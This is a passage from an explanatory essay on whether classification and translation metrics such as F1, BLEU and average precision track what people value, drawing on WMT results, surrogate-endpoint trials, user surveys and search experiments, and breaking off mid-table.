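The review also relied on an F1 score. For part of the screening, a language model cut the 2,189 papers to 522. Bean and colleagues report that it had an F1 of 84% on 50 hand-labelled papers. The experts checked all 522 by hand, so they could remove any paper the model had wrongly kept, but they never saw the ones it had wrongly dropped. Recall therefore mattered much more than precision, and an F1 of 84% is compatible with any recall from 72% to 100%.

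### BLEU and the human raters

Machine translation researchers have tested their metrics more regularly than researchers in most other fields. Since 2007, the organisers of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, have compared automatic metrics with human ratings of competing systems' translations.

The best-known translation metric is BLEU, which dates from 2002. It measures the share of short word sequences in a translation that also appear in a human reference translation. This is a form of precision. BLEU also penalizes translations that are too short.

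*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Reiter called correlations of at least 0.85 high and those between 0.70 and 0.85 medium. He adapted these limits from criteria that a German medical institute uses to decide whether a laboratory result can stand in for a patient's health.

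Most of the correlations were medium or high when researchers used BLEU to compare whole translation systems, but they were poor for individual translations and for systems that generate text from data. Reiter concluded that developers could use BLEU to discard bad ideas quickly, its original purpose, but that researchers should not use it as the main evidence that a new method works.

He also worried about how much the correlations varied between similar tests. For German-to-English news translation, BLEU's correlation with human rankings was 0.12 at WMT in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English-to-German, it was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. A developer who had seen only one year's results could have formed a very different opinion of BLEU depending on the year.

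Even the high correlations were mostly with people's opinions of the output. Only one of the 34 papers compared BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the systems' output, and all the correlations it reported were low or negative. None of the papers studied people using a system in ordinary life.

### High correlations and close contests

The correlation between a metric and the property it stands for can be high across many systems because the metric gives one very bad system a bad score. The five invented classifiers in this table show how.

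| System | F1 | Hours of work saved per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 70 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 72 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 75 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 78 |

The correlation between F1 and hours saved is 0.98, but F1 ranks system 5 only third, behind the second-best system, even though system 5 saves the most time. Without system 1, the correlation falls to 0.16, and F1 orders three of the six remaining pairs correctly, no better than chance. The 0.98 is therefore little help in choosing among the four good systems. A buyer misled by F1 would lose only three hours a month, but the correlation does not show that either.

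In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found the same effect in the WMT 2019 results. They recalculated the correlations after removing outliers, meaning systems whose human ratings were unusually far from the median. Two of the 22 English-to-German systems were outliers, and removing them lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation of YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with the source text, fell from 0.92 to −0.01, because its scores had distinguished one terrible system from the rest but were otherwise uninformative.

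Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. Most metrics gave too high a score to one poor Gujarati-to-English system, and excluding that system raised BLEU's correlation with human ratings from 0.83 to 0.97. Scoring a poor system too high is still a fault in a metric, so publishing only the second figure would be misleading.

The WMT organisers noticed that some metrics correlated poorly with human ratings of the best four systems and suspected that metrics failed on good translations. Mathur and colleagues found that correlations were also unstable for groups of four systems at other levels of quality. In German-to-English translation, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth. Four systems of similar quality are too few to give a reliable correlation.

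They therefore looked at 1,362 pairs of systems, which is closer to how researchers use a metric. Human raters found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs with a statistically significant BLEU gap of up to three points, and in about a quarter of those with a gap of three to five points. Raters also preferred one system in half of the pairs whose BLEU scores did not differ significantly.

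Mathur and colleagues compared the errors of five metrics, including BLEU, and found that all five shared more than half of the errors that any one of them made, so using several metrics would not have solved the problem.

### The results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers later trained neural networks on human ratings to predict how people would rate new translations. In the subtitle of *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) told readers to stop using BLEU because neural metrics were better and more robust.

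The results three years later were less clear. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each pair. Their main measure for whole systems is roughly the share of system pairs that a metric and the human raters ranked in the same order, adjusted for how certain each difference is. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model that the organisers asked for ratings, scored 0.849. BLEU scored 0.770, and COMET22, a neural metric trained on ratings from earlier competitions, scored 0.709.

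One metric in the test, chrF, is itself an F-score. It computes precision and recall from the short character sequences that a translation shares with a reference, and combines them with beta set to 2. It scored 0.789. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models, reports that chrF scored 0.890 on a variant of the same measure in the 2026 competition, for eight translation directions. This is fairly good evidence that one F-score agrees with people's opinions of translation systems. The evidence does not transfer to classifiers, because overlap with a reference translation differs from a count of correct labels.

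GPT-4.1 was much weaker at ranking different translations of the same passage, scoring 0.489 on the organisers' measure compared with 0.554 for chrF. A metric that helps a company choose a translation system may therefore be a poor way to decide which of that system's translations need correcting.

Lavie and colleagues did not find out why the older metrics did so well. They had deliberately chosen difficult texts, used longer passages than before and included more languages, and any of these changes could have favoured the older metrics. Metrics that had done well in earlier competitions did not always do well under these conditions.

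Some systems also failed in a new way, by translating into the wrong dialect or script. For example, systems that should have produced Egyptian Arabic often produced Modern Standard Arabic. These systems passed an automatic filter and went on to the human evaluation.

The organisers then tested how well each metric detected catastrophic translations, which they defined as those with a human rating below 10 out of 100. For each metric, they used the threshold that gave the highest F1. On Egyptian Arabic, the language model Claude 4 reached an F1 of 77%, a second human rater reached 98%, and a metric deliberately given only the source text, without the translation, reached 76%. Flagging every translation would also score 76% if about 61% of them were catastrophic. On Serbian, the source-only metric scored 8%, GPT-4.1 74% and the second rater 86%, so the metrics' scores were more informative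 there.

Lavie and colleagues also estimated that a BLEU gap of about 0.9 points between two systems has an 80% chance of being statistically significant. The gap has to be 3.0 points to have an 80% chance of matching a significant difference in the human ratings. A statistical test on the metric alone can therefore show that one system's score is really higher, but not that people will notice the difference.

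### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure or tumour size that stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as living longer. Reiter compares using BLEU to judging an AIDS drug by viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood. Trials that use surrogates finish sooner and need fewer patients, but their conclusions about patient outcomes can be badly wrong.

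After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did. Researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

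Extra beats did correlate with sudden death, but a damaged heart can cause both. The drugs removed the extra beats without repairing the damage, and they could also trigger fatal rhythms. Nobody could have found that danger in data on untreated patients, however strong the correlation.

In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates. A test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. The surrogate must predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it, so patients with the same surrogate value should do equally well whichever treatment they received. The heart drugs failed because they affected survival in ways that the count of extra beats did not capture.

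F1 meets Prentice's criterion only if people do equally well with any two classifiers that have the same F1. It fails for the hospital that considers a miss as bad as nine false alarms, because classifiers C and D had the same F1 but C's errors did nearly three times as much harm as D's.

Few surrogates meet such a strict standard, but a metric that fails it may still be good enough for many decisions. Medical researchers often use a weaker test, checking across many trials whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. The equivalent for a classifier would be to look at many cases where one system replaced another and compare the change in F1 with the change in an outcome such as hours saved.

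### When developers optimise the metric

A metric that passes such a test can stop tracking the property it stands for once people try to raise it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control.

The score on any imperfect metric depends partly on things other than the property it stands for. A developer trying to raise the score will raise the property, those other things, or both, depending on which is easiest. Suppose a translation program writes 100 equally good versions of a sentence, and a metric's ratings of them vary randomly with a standard deviation of five points. If the program keeps the version with the highest rating, its score will be about 12.5 points above the average, although the translation is no better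 than the others.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that generate several translations and choose among them with similar metrics. Developers can also use a metric as a reward during training. At WMT in 2024, the translation system Unbabel-Tower70B came first on the automatic scores but not consistently with human raters. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) thought this was probably because its developers had optimised it on COMET, one of the metrics behind the automatic ranking.

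Lavie and colleagues looked for this effect across the 2025 competition. They recalculated how well each metric matched the human raters, but included only translation systems whose developers were unlikely to have tuned them on metrics. These were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Metric | All translation systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics |
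|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Trained metric using the translation alone | 0.572 | 0.684 |

COMET22 improved considerably, while BLEU and chrF, which modern developers rarely use as training targets, hardly changed. Goodhart's law would predict this. But the organisers compared two groups of systems that may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that trains the same system with and without the metric.

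The last row suggests that the problem extends beyond COMET22. The metric in that row ignores the source text, so it cannot measure whether a translation is faithful, and developers had little reason to optimize for it. But it is built on the same language model as COMET22 and was also trained on past WMT ratings. Systems tuned on one learned metric may well have picked up traits that other learned metrics also score highly.

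Even among the systems unlikely to have been tuned, COMET22 only matched BLEU. Tuning can explain why COMET22 fell behind BLEU in 2025, but not why it lost the advantage that neural metrics had in 2022.

Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. WMT (2026) planned not to rely on automatic scores to eliminate weak systems before the human evaluation in that year's competition.

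F1 can have the same problem. Lipton and colleagues set thresholds to maximise average F1, and the thresholds that did so put the label "Platypus" on more than a third of the biomedical articles. A study that found a link between F1 and usefulness in systems built for other goals would not show that the link holds when systems are tuned to maximise F1.

### Questions to ask about a study of people

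It matters which outcome the researchers measured, because a system can improve one of satisfaction, speed, correct decisions or patients' health without improving the others. A rater who reads a translation and likes it, for example, has not tried to use it for anything. If the outcome is time, it also matters whether the researchers counted all the work. A hospital testing whether a higher Dice coefficient saves doctors time should count the time they spend checking outlines that need no correction, as well as the time they spend correcting the others.

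The range of scores the systems cover limits what a study can show. A study that compares an F1 of 0.3 with one of 0.9 can show that very bad systems are less useful than good ones, which few people doubt. It gives little evidence about whether a rise from 0.80 to 0.82, a gain for which a developer might switch systems, makes a classifier more useful. If all the systems have similar scores, a real effect of F1 may be too small to detect, particularly with few participants.

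The result of a user study can depend on who the users were and what they were trying to do. Paid volunteers may be more patient with false alarms than staff who deal with them every day, and specialists may notice errors that students miss. An average can also hide opposite effects. If half the participants need high recall and half need high precision, a higher F1 could help one group and harm the other while the average stays the same.

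Experiments that vary a classifier's score give stronger evidence that the score affects usefulness than studies that only observe it. If companies with better classifiers have more satisfied customers, those companies may also have better interfaces and more support staff, so raising F1 alone might achieve nothing. Researchers can rule out this explanation by randomly assigning people to systems that differ only in their output, as some search experiments do. The result may still depend on how they changed the output. Deleting correct results at random lowers recall, but a real classifier's errors tend to cluster on difficult or unusual items, and users may find those errors easier or harder to work around than random ones.

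## Surveys: which errors prospective users say they would accept

Surveys can supply the data on users' preferences that van Rijsbergen lacked. They are cheap, and researchers can run them before the system exists, but respondents have to imagine living with its errors.

### One burglar alarm, two responses

In *How Good is 85%?*, Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015) described four hypothetical applications to 50 people and asked how acceptable they would find the accuracy of each. Two were versions of a home alarm that recognises residents and responds when a stranger enters alone, one by texting the owner and the other by calling the police. The other two were a monitor that tracks each appliance's electricity use and a phone app that locates colleagues at work.

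Each application had 16 scenarios, combining four levels of precision with four levels of recall (0.5, 0.66, 0.833 and 1). The scenarios gave counts instead of percentages because people reason better about counts. In one, the owner of the electricity monitor uses a clothes dryer ten times in three months. The monitor correctly identifies eight of these uses and attributes two to another appliance. It also reports the dryer twice when something else was running. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to find the accuracy acceptable, to find the system useful, and to start using it within six months.

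Kay and colleagues then looked for a formula that predicted whether a person would accept a given precision P and recall R. They considered weighted power means:

M = [αP^p + (1 − α)R^p]^(1/p)

The weight on precision, α, ranges from 0, where only recall matters, to 1, where only precision matters. The exponent p sets the type of mean. It is the ordinary average when p is 1, the harmonic mean when p is −1, and the geometric mean, P^α × R^(1−α), in the limit as p approaches 0. When p is −1, the formula is F-beta with α = 1/(1 + beta²), so α is 0.5 for F1. A regression estimated a separate α for each application and allowed for differences in how lenient people were.

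The table gives the estimates. It also shows the geometric version of M for systems A and B from the first section, calculated as if they were detecting intruders or appliances.

| Application | Weight on precision, α | M for system A | M for system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm that texts the owner | 0.36 | 0.778 | 0.701 |
| Electricity monitor | 0.49 | 0.738 | 0.741 |
| Location tracker | 0.49 | 0.738 | 0.741 |
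| Alarm that calls the police | 0.53 | 0.726 | 0.754 |

System A, which has the higher recall, would suit the alarm that sends texts, and system B would suit the one that calls the police. Yet F1 ranks B slightly higher for both alarms, because it does not depend on what happens after an alert. When M rose by 0.01, the odds that a person would accept the accuracy typically rose by about 20%, so for the texting alarm the odds would be roughly four times as high for A as for B.

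We can also express the preferences as an exchange rate. With the geometric mean, a few extra alerts raise M if the share of them that are genuine is above α times the current precision. At a precision of 0.75, the estimates imply that householders would accept up to 2.7 false texts for each extra intruder detected, but only 1.5 false calls to the police. The survey did not cover the preferences of the police, who would have to respond to the false calls.

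The estimates are rough. One group of 24 people rated both alarms, and their α was 0.42 for texts and 0.53 for police calls, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.01 to 0.22. A second group of 26 rated the texting alarm along with the monitor and the tracker, and their α for the texting alarm was 0.30. The figure of 0.36 combines the two groups, whose values for the texting alarm differ by 0.12, about as much as the first group's values for the two alarms. The response to an alert therefore fairly clearly affects people's preferences, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

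Experts consulted for *MULTI-CASE* (2024), which describes a system for investigators, drew a similar distinction. They often wanted fewer misses from tools that an analyst operates, since a missed lead might ruin an investigation. They wanted fewer false positives from automated tools, since a wrong attribution could seriously harm an innocent person.

The survey also bears on van Rijsbergen's choice of the harmonic mean. Kay and colleagues started with equal odds for the three types of mean and ended with a probability of 0.81 for the geometric mean and 0.17 for the harmonic, leaving about 0.02 for the ordinary average. But no scenario had a precision or recall below 0.5, and above that level the geometric and harmonic means are always close. With equal weights, the biggest gap in the survey was between a geometric mean of 0.71 and a harmonic mean of 0.67. The result therefore provides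 little evidence about lopsided systems, such as one with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3, where the choice of mean matters most.

Kay and colleagues compared only ways of averaging precision and recall. They left out true negatives because it was unclear what a correctly silent alarm would mean to its owner. They also did not test a model with a fixed penalty for each miss and each false alarm, so their results cannot show whether the number of false alarms people would accept to avoid one miss changes as a system improves, as it does under F1.

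### Forecasts that people already used

Kay and colleagues tested their method on weather forecasts in a second survey, because people experience a forecast's errors without knowing its exact accuracy. They asked 22 people to rate the rain predictions of the apps and websites they used, and obtained records of how accurate those predictions had been in Seattle. Each participant also rated eight hypothetical levels of accuracy for one of the services.

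The researchers then predicted each person's rating of the real service from that person's imaginary ratings and the other participants' answers. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. Always guessing the median rating would have given an average error of 1.09 points, so using the survey answers reduced the error by only about 15%. Guessing the median was already fairly accurate because most people found their forecasts acceptable.

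The survey did better at identifying which error people minded more. The estimated α was 0.46, a slight preference for recall. When asked directly, 88% of participants said that unexpected rain was worse than a forecast of rain that never came.

Participants rated real forecasts higher than imaginary ones with the same accuracy, and their ratings of real forecasts varied less with accuracy. A developer who relied on ratings of imaginary forecasts would therefore overestimate how much an improvement in precision or recall would raise users' ratings.

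The correlation between finding a forecast's accuracy acceptable and finding the forecast useful was also much weaker for services people already used (0.37) than in the imaginary scenarios (0.98). Only the error counts change between imaginary scenarios, so participants have little else to base a usefulness rating on. Real services also differ in convenience, and their usefulness correlated more strongly with ease of use (0.55) than with acceptable accuracy.

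Part of the drop may be due to how similar the ratings of real forecasts were, but the 0.98 still mostly reflects the survey's design and is poor evidence that accuracy determines usefulness. Both ratings are opinions, and nobody measured whether people with better forecasts got wet less often.

The survey method is more convincing for choosing the weight on precision than for predicting satisfaction. Kay and colleagues consider 20 to 25 people per application enough to choose the weight, and surveying that many costs far less than installing alarms in homes.

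### Recovering a metric from choices

Rating 16 scenarios is tedious, and most people cannot say outright how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, the ratio called r in earlier sections. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method called metric elicitation, in which a person sees the results of two classifiers at a time and says which is better. A program uses the answers to work out the person's preferred metric.

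In the simplest version, the person has a fixed r but does not need to know it. The best threshold for that person is 1/(1 + r), so we can find r by finding the threshold whose results the person likes best. As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the person likes the results steadily more up to the best threshold and steadily less after it. When the person chooses between two neighbouring thresholds, the best one must therefore lie either between them or on the side of the one chosen.

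Suppose a model correctly estimates the cancer risk of 3,200 patients, whose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a doctor considers a miss as bad as four false alarms. The doctor sees only the middle two columns of this table, but the doctor's choices depend on the last column, which is four times the number of misses plus the number of false alarms.

| Threshold | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total harm, in false alarms |
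|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 0.125 | 25 | 1,225 | 1,325 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 900 | 1,300 |
| 0.375 | 225 | 625 | 1,525 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 0.75 | 900 | 100 | 3,700 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 0 | 6,400 |

1. The program starts with the whole range and compares thresholds a quarter of the way apart. The doctor prefers 0.25 to both 0 and 0.5, so the best threshold is between 0 and 0.5.
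2. The program divides that range into quarters. The doctor prefers 0.125 to 0, and 0.25 to both 0.125 and 0.375, which narrows the range to between 0.125 and 0.375.
3. Each further round halves the range again. After five rounds it runs from 0.188 to 0.219, and the program reports the midpoint, 0.203. This corresponds to an r of 3.9, close to the true value of 4.

Each round takes at most three choices, so the doctor makes no more than 15. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that the number of choices grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required, and that no method can do better. The last choices are difficult because the options are nearly equal, but this also means a wrong answer does little damage. A longer procedure, which also searches among the worst possible classifiers, covers metrics such as F-beta. In their experiments, a computer using a known formula answered in place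 of a person, and the program recovered simple weights almost exactly.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, reported the first test with real people. Ten participants aged 25 to 28 compared classifiers for diagnosing breast cancer, with results for 100 patients shown as flow charts and bar charts. The program's weights imply an r of 6 or 7 for six participants, about 2 for two, and 31 for the other two. The search stopped when the range was no wider than 0.05, so it could not distinguish between people who care a great deal about misses. For example, an r of 31 corresponds to a threshold of 0.031, and an r of 60 to 0.016.

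Each participant then chose between the classifiers in 15 more pairs, selected at random. The elicited metrics matched 73% to 100% of each person's choices, averaging 91%. Ali and colleagues note that they had no baseline, but their method of selecting the pairs allows a rough one. In about half of such pairs, one classifier has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, so any sensible metric will score it higher. For a person with an r of 7, plain accuracy would match about 80% of choices, and a rule of always choosing fewer misses would match about 95%. High agreement on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that the program found the right r.

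The interviews suggest that some participants did use a rule like that. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) reports that most said they preferred the system with fewer misses, although one stopped preferring it when there were very many false positives. All ten thought a miss was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare two charts, which is the best argument for the method. Some also wanted to know the stage of the cancers, which the charts did not show and which would affect how harmful a miss was.

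Later work has mainly extended the theory. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) added monetary costs and delays, and tested the method on synthetic data. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) develops a related procedure for classifiers that can answer with a set of possible labels instead of just one.

### False positives per extra cancer

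Health researchers have asked much larger groups about r. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (2013), Boone, Mallett and colleagues asked 72 patients and 50 professionals to choose between two versions of a bowel scan. The standard version found 85% of cancers and correctly cleared 95% of people without cancer. The enhanced version found 95% of cancers but cleared fewer people without cancer. The researchers varied that number to find the point at which each participant would switch to the standard scan.

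At an assumed prevalence of two cancers per 1,000 people, the median patient accepted 4,250 extra false positives for each extra cancer found, and the median professional accepted 1,250. The standard scan would have an F1 of only 0.06, and from there F1 rises only if each extra cancer found brings fewer than about 31 extra false positives. Ranking by F1 would therefore rule out trades that nearly everyone in the study would have accepted.

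For polyps, growths that can become cancerous, the published medians were 22 false positives for patients and 6 for professionals. These figures apparently count false positives among everyone screened, including the quarter who had polyps. Excluding them lowers the medians to 16.5 and 4.5, still well above F1's limit of about 1.8.

The patients may not have meant what their answers imply. Boone and colleagues had told them that a false positive leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy, and that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, 4,250 colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found. The survey also offered no figure higher than 4,250, and 27 of the 72 patients would not give up the extra detection even then, compared with 3 of the 50 professionals. After seeing extra slides about the harms, about a third of the people who had accepted even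 the highest figure changed their minds. The median would probably have been different if everyone had seen those slides from the start.

*Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,018 UK adults, who chose between two screening programmes and no screening. The published estimates imply that people weighed one missed cancer about as heavily as ten false positives, far fewer than the 4,250 in the bowel-scan study. This survey listed deaths separately, and people weighed one death as heavily as well over 100 false positives. A miss therefore mostly meant false reassurance and a delay, whereas in the bowel-scan study it also carried the risk of death. An r from one survey doesn't transfer to a classifier whose misses have different consequences.

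For many people, a single r may not describe their preferences at all. About two-thirds of Dennison and colleagues' participants strongly favoured screening and paid attention mainly to deaths prevented. In the researchers' model, this group had a 76% to 92% chance of accepting a programme that offered only harms. Only about a quarter of participants weighed benefits against harms in the way an exchange rate requires.

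People might also choose differently in a clinic than in a survey. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a study of Australian women's preferences, warns that stated preferences may differ from true ones, partly because patients are unlikely to face such a choice in practice.

### Misses that matter more than others

Precision and recall count every miss equally, as do most of these surveys. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed people sequences of railway images in which red highlights marked everyone a detector had supposedly found. Müller placed the highlights by hand to control the errors. In one experiment, 33 participants rated the detector from 0 to 100, giving it an average of 95.1 when it made no errors, 78.8 when it raised a false alarm and 65.3 when it missed someone.

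Ratings for misses varied widely. The rating was 38.3 when the missed person was on the track and close to the train, and 80.1 when the person was far away and off the track, slightly better than for the average false alarm. Müller had told participants that the detector could not judge danger and that its only task was to find people, but they still gave it lower ratings for missing people at risk. Their ratings were arguably unfair as a measure of how well it did that task, but someone deciding whether to put the detector on a train would have good reason to care where the missed people were standing. Two detectors with the same F1 could differ greatly in this respect.

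The ratings also depended on how Müller asked for them. Participants rated the ten images in a sequence one by one and then the sequence as a whole. For sequences with a miss, the single-image ratings averaged 76.1, almost 11 points higher than the same people's ratings of the whole sequence.

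## Experiments with people using better and worse systems

Unlike survey respondents, participants in an experiment use the systems, so researchers can measure how well participants do the same task with higher- and lower-scoring systems. Many of the early experiments were on search engines, and most of those used average precision instead of the F-score.

### Average precision

Average precision scores ranked lists. For one search, the evaluator takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counts zero for every relevant document the system did not return, and averages these numbers. The zeros make the score depend on recall as well as precision, as Scholer and Turpin explain in *Metric and Relevance Mismatch in Retrieval Evaluation* (2009).

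Suppose three relevant documents exist and a list of ten results has two of them, in first and fourth place. The precision is 1 at the first rank and 2/4 at the fourth, and the missing document counts as zero, so average precision is 0.50. If the two documents were in ninth and tenth place, average precision would be 0.10. F1 doesn't depend on the order of the ten results, so it would be 0.31 either way.

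Average precision is therefore not a version of the F-score, although it also combines precision and recall into one number. Experiments that use it test van Rijsbergen's assumption that more effective retrieval satisfies users more, but not whether the harmonic mean is the right way to measure effectiveness. Researchers usually take the mean of average precision over many searches, and the figures below are such means unless they concern a single topic.

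### Better rankings, little gain

In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000), 12 librarians and 12 graduate students searched newspaper articles for answers to six questions, such as which countries import Cuban sugar. They had 20 minutes per question. Each person used a basic ranking formula for three questions and an improved one for the other three, with the same interface for both.

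The researchers had chosen the improved formula because it raised average precision by 81% on 14 older questions. On the six new questions, it raised average precision by only 18%, from 0.275 to 0.324. The searchers found 33% of the correct answers with the basic formula and 39% with the improved one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

Hersh and colleagues went too far in concluding that laboratory scores and experiments with users do not give the same results. The searchers' results also improved by 18%, and an experiment with six questions could easily miss a real gain of that size. The results for individual questions are a better reason to doubt that laboratory gains carry over to users. The searchers' whole gain came from the question about Cuban sugar. On a question about countries with falling birth rates, the improved formula more than quadrupled average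 precision, but the searchers did no better.

Andrew Turpin and William Hersh ran a follow-up in 2001, which Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues describe in *The Good and the Bad System* (2008). Another 24 people searched for answers to six factual questions, using systems with average precisions of 0.27 and 0.35. They did not answer significantly more questions with the better system.

Both experiments compared systems with fairly similar scores. *When Will Information Retrieval Be “Good Enough”?* (Allan, Carterette and Lewis, 2005) tested larger differences. The researchers took the output of a real search system and corrected it step by step, using passages that annotators had marked as relevant, to produce lists with scores from 50% to 98%. The score was bpref, the average share of irrelevant text that ranks below each piece of relevant text. Participants had to find every part of an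 answer, such as all the US states and territories that hold caucuses, with no time limit. The analysis covered 27 people and 45 topics.

Between the lowest and the highest level of quality, the average time fell from 58 minutes to 40, and the share of the answer that people found rose from 38% to 56%. The share found per minute rose between scores of 50% and 60% and again above 90%, but hardly changed in between. The unmodified search system averaged 62%, so its users might have noticed little difference until its score rose above 90%.

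The flat stretch is less certain than it looks, because the topics changed along with the quality. The levels from 50% to 70% contained only topics on which the original system had done badly, and the 93% and 98% levels only topics on which it had done well. Allan and colleagues found the same trends within each group of topics, but only eight topics contributed to the lowest level.

Even with nearly perfect lists, the average participant stopped after finding less than 60% of the answer. Higher recall helps people only if the additional results are high enough in the list for them to reach before they stop.

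Turpin and Scholer (2006), in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, also constructed result lists, with average precision ranging from 0.55 to 0.95. Thirty people searched on 50 topics. Higher average precision had no significant effect on how long they took to find one relevant document, and was only weakly related to how many relevant documents they found in five minutes.

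A reader commenting on Tunkelang's *A Utilitarian View of IR Evaluation* (2008) objected that these scores were far above those of real systems, the best of which typically reached 0.30 to 0.35 on comparable tests. Near the top of the scale, small changes in a list have a large effect on the score. If a topic's only two relevant documents are in first and second place, average precision is 1. Moving the second document down one place lowers it to 0.83, but the list changes so little that it is not surprising that searchers don't notice.

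### Larger differences between systems

Al-Maskari and colleagues tested systems with low scores that differed widely in relative terms. They ran 56 topics through three search engines and, for each topic, kept the engines with the highest and lowest average precision. Fifty-six students each searched on eight topics, four with the better engine and four with the worse, without knowing which was which. The students had seven minutes per topic to save as many relevant documents as they could.

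Average precision was 0.20 for the better engines and 0.05 for the worse ones. With the better engines, students saved 3.37 relevant documents per topic instead of 2.21, entered fewer queries (3.27 instead of 4.09), and saved the first relevant document sooner (after 1.47 minutes instead of 1.83). They were slightly more satisfied, at 2.34 instead of 2.04 on a four-point scale.

These counts include only documents that the official assessors had also judged relevant, which favours average precision because it relies on the same judgements. But the students also saved more documents with the better engines when all saved documents were counted, 5.31 instead of 3.96.

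The researchers then sorted the topics by the difference in average precision and divided them into four groups of 14.

| Difference between the engines | Average precision, worse and better | Relevant documents saved, worse and better | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.05 and 0.47 | 3.16 and 5.00 | Yes |
| Second largest | 0.04 and 0.19 | 2.18 and 4.08 | Yes |
| Third largest | 0.07 and 0.12 | 1.87 and 2.49 | Borderline |
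| Smallest | 0.02 and 0.03 | 1.61 and 1.98 | No |

The gain in documents was about the same in the top two groups, although the difference in average precision was almost three times as large in the first group. So a difference in the score indicated which engine would help more, but poorly predicted how much more.

The researchers also grouped the topics by relative difference. In the group with the smallest difference, the systems scored 0.11 and 0.14, and students saved 2.32 and 2.50 documents respectively, which was not a significant difference. The better system in Turpin and Hersh's experiment had a similar relative advantage, about 30%, and the better system in Hersh and colleagues' experiment had a smaller one. The results therefore conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Differences of 30% or less produced gains too small for experiments of this size to detect, while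 a fourfold difference produced an obvious gain.

Developers rarely choose between systems whose scores differ by a factor of four. Al-Maskari and colleagues conclude that users notice even small improvements, but the results from the group with the smallest difference give little support for that, because they are consistent with both a gain of about a fifth in documents saved and no gain at all.

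The number of relevant documents the students saved correlated more strongly with the precision of the first 200 results, which was as many as they could see, than with average precision (0.62 compared with 0.42). The result for precision is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing F1, because F1 ranks engines in the same order as precision when they return the same number of results.

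However, the correlation of 0.62 probably exaggerates the benefit of a better engine, because it also reflects differences between topics. If hundreds of documents on a topic are relevant, any engine is likely to have high precision and any student is likely to find many of them. Satisfaction correlated at only 0.36 with the precision of the first 200 results, and at 0.12 with average precision.

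In a large crowdsourced comparison of search results in 2010, users also generally preferred the rankings that scored higher. The measures that best matched their choices give more weight to relevant results near the top of the list, which F1 does not do.

### The metric and the task

Average precision can be a poor guide for people who want only one relevant document, a group William Cooper described. Suppose a topic has ten relevant documents. One system puts a relevant document first and finds no others, so its average precision is 0.10. Another puts an irrelevant document first and the ten relevant ones directly after it, for an average precision of 0.80. The first system is slightly better for a person who wants one document.

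This may be why Turpin and Scholer found no link between average precision and the time people took to find one document. When they looked only at whether the first result was relevant, they found a weak but significant relationship.

Scholer and Turpin tested this explanation directly. They gave students lists of ten results. The first result was irrelevant, marginally relevant or highly relevant, and the other nine followed the same pattern of relevant and irrelevant documents in every list. The students looked for one useful document, imagining that their boss urgently needed information. The analysis covered 37 students.

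| First result | Mean time | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 118 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Marginally relevant | 113 seconds | 81 seconds |
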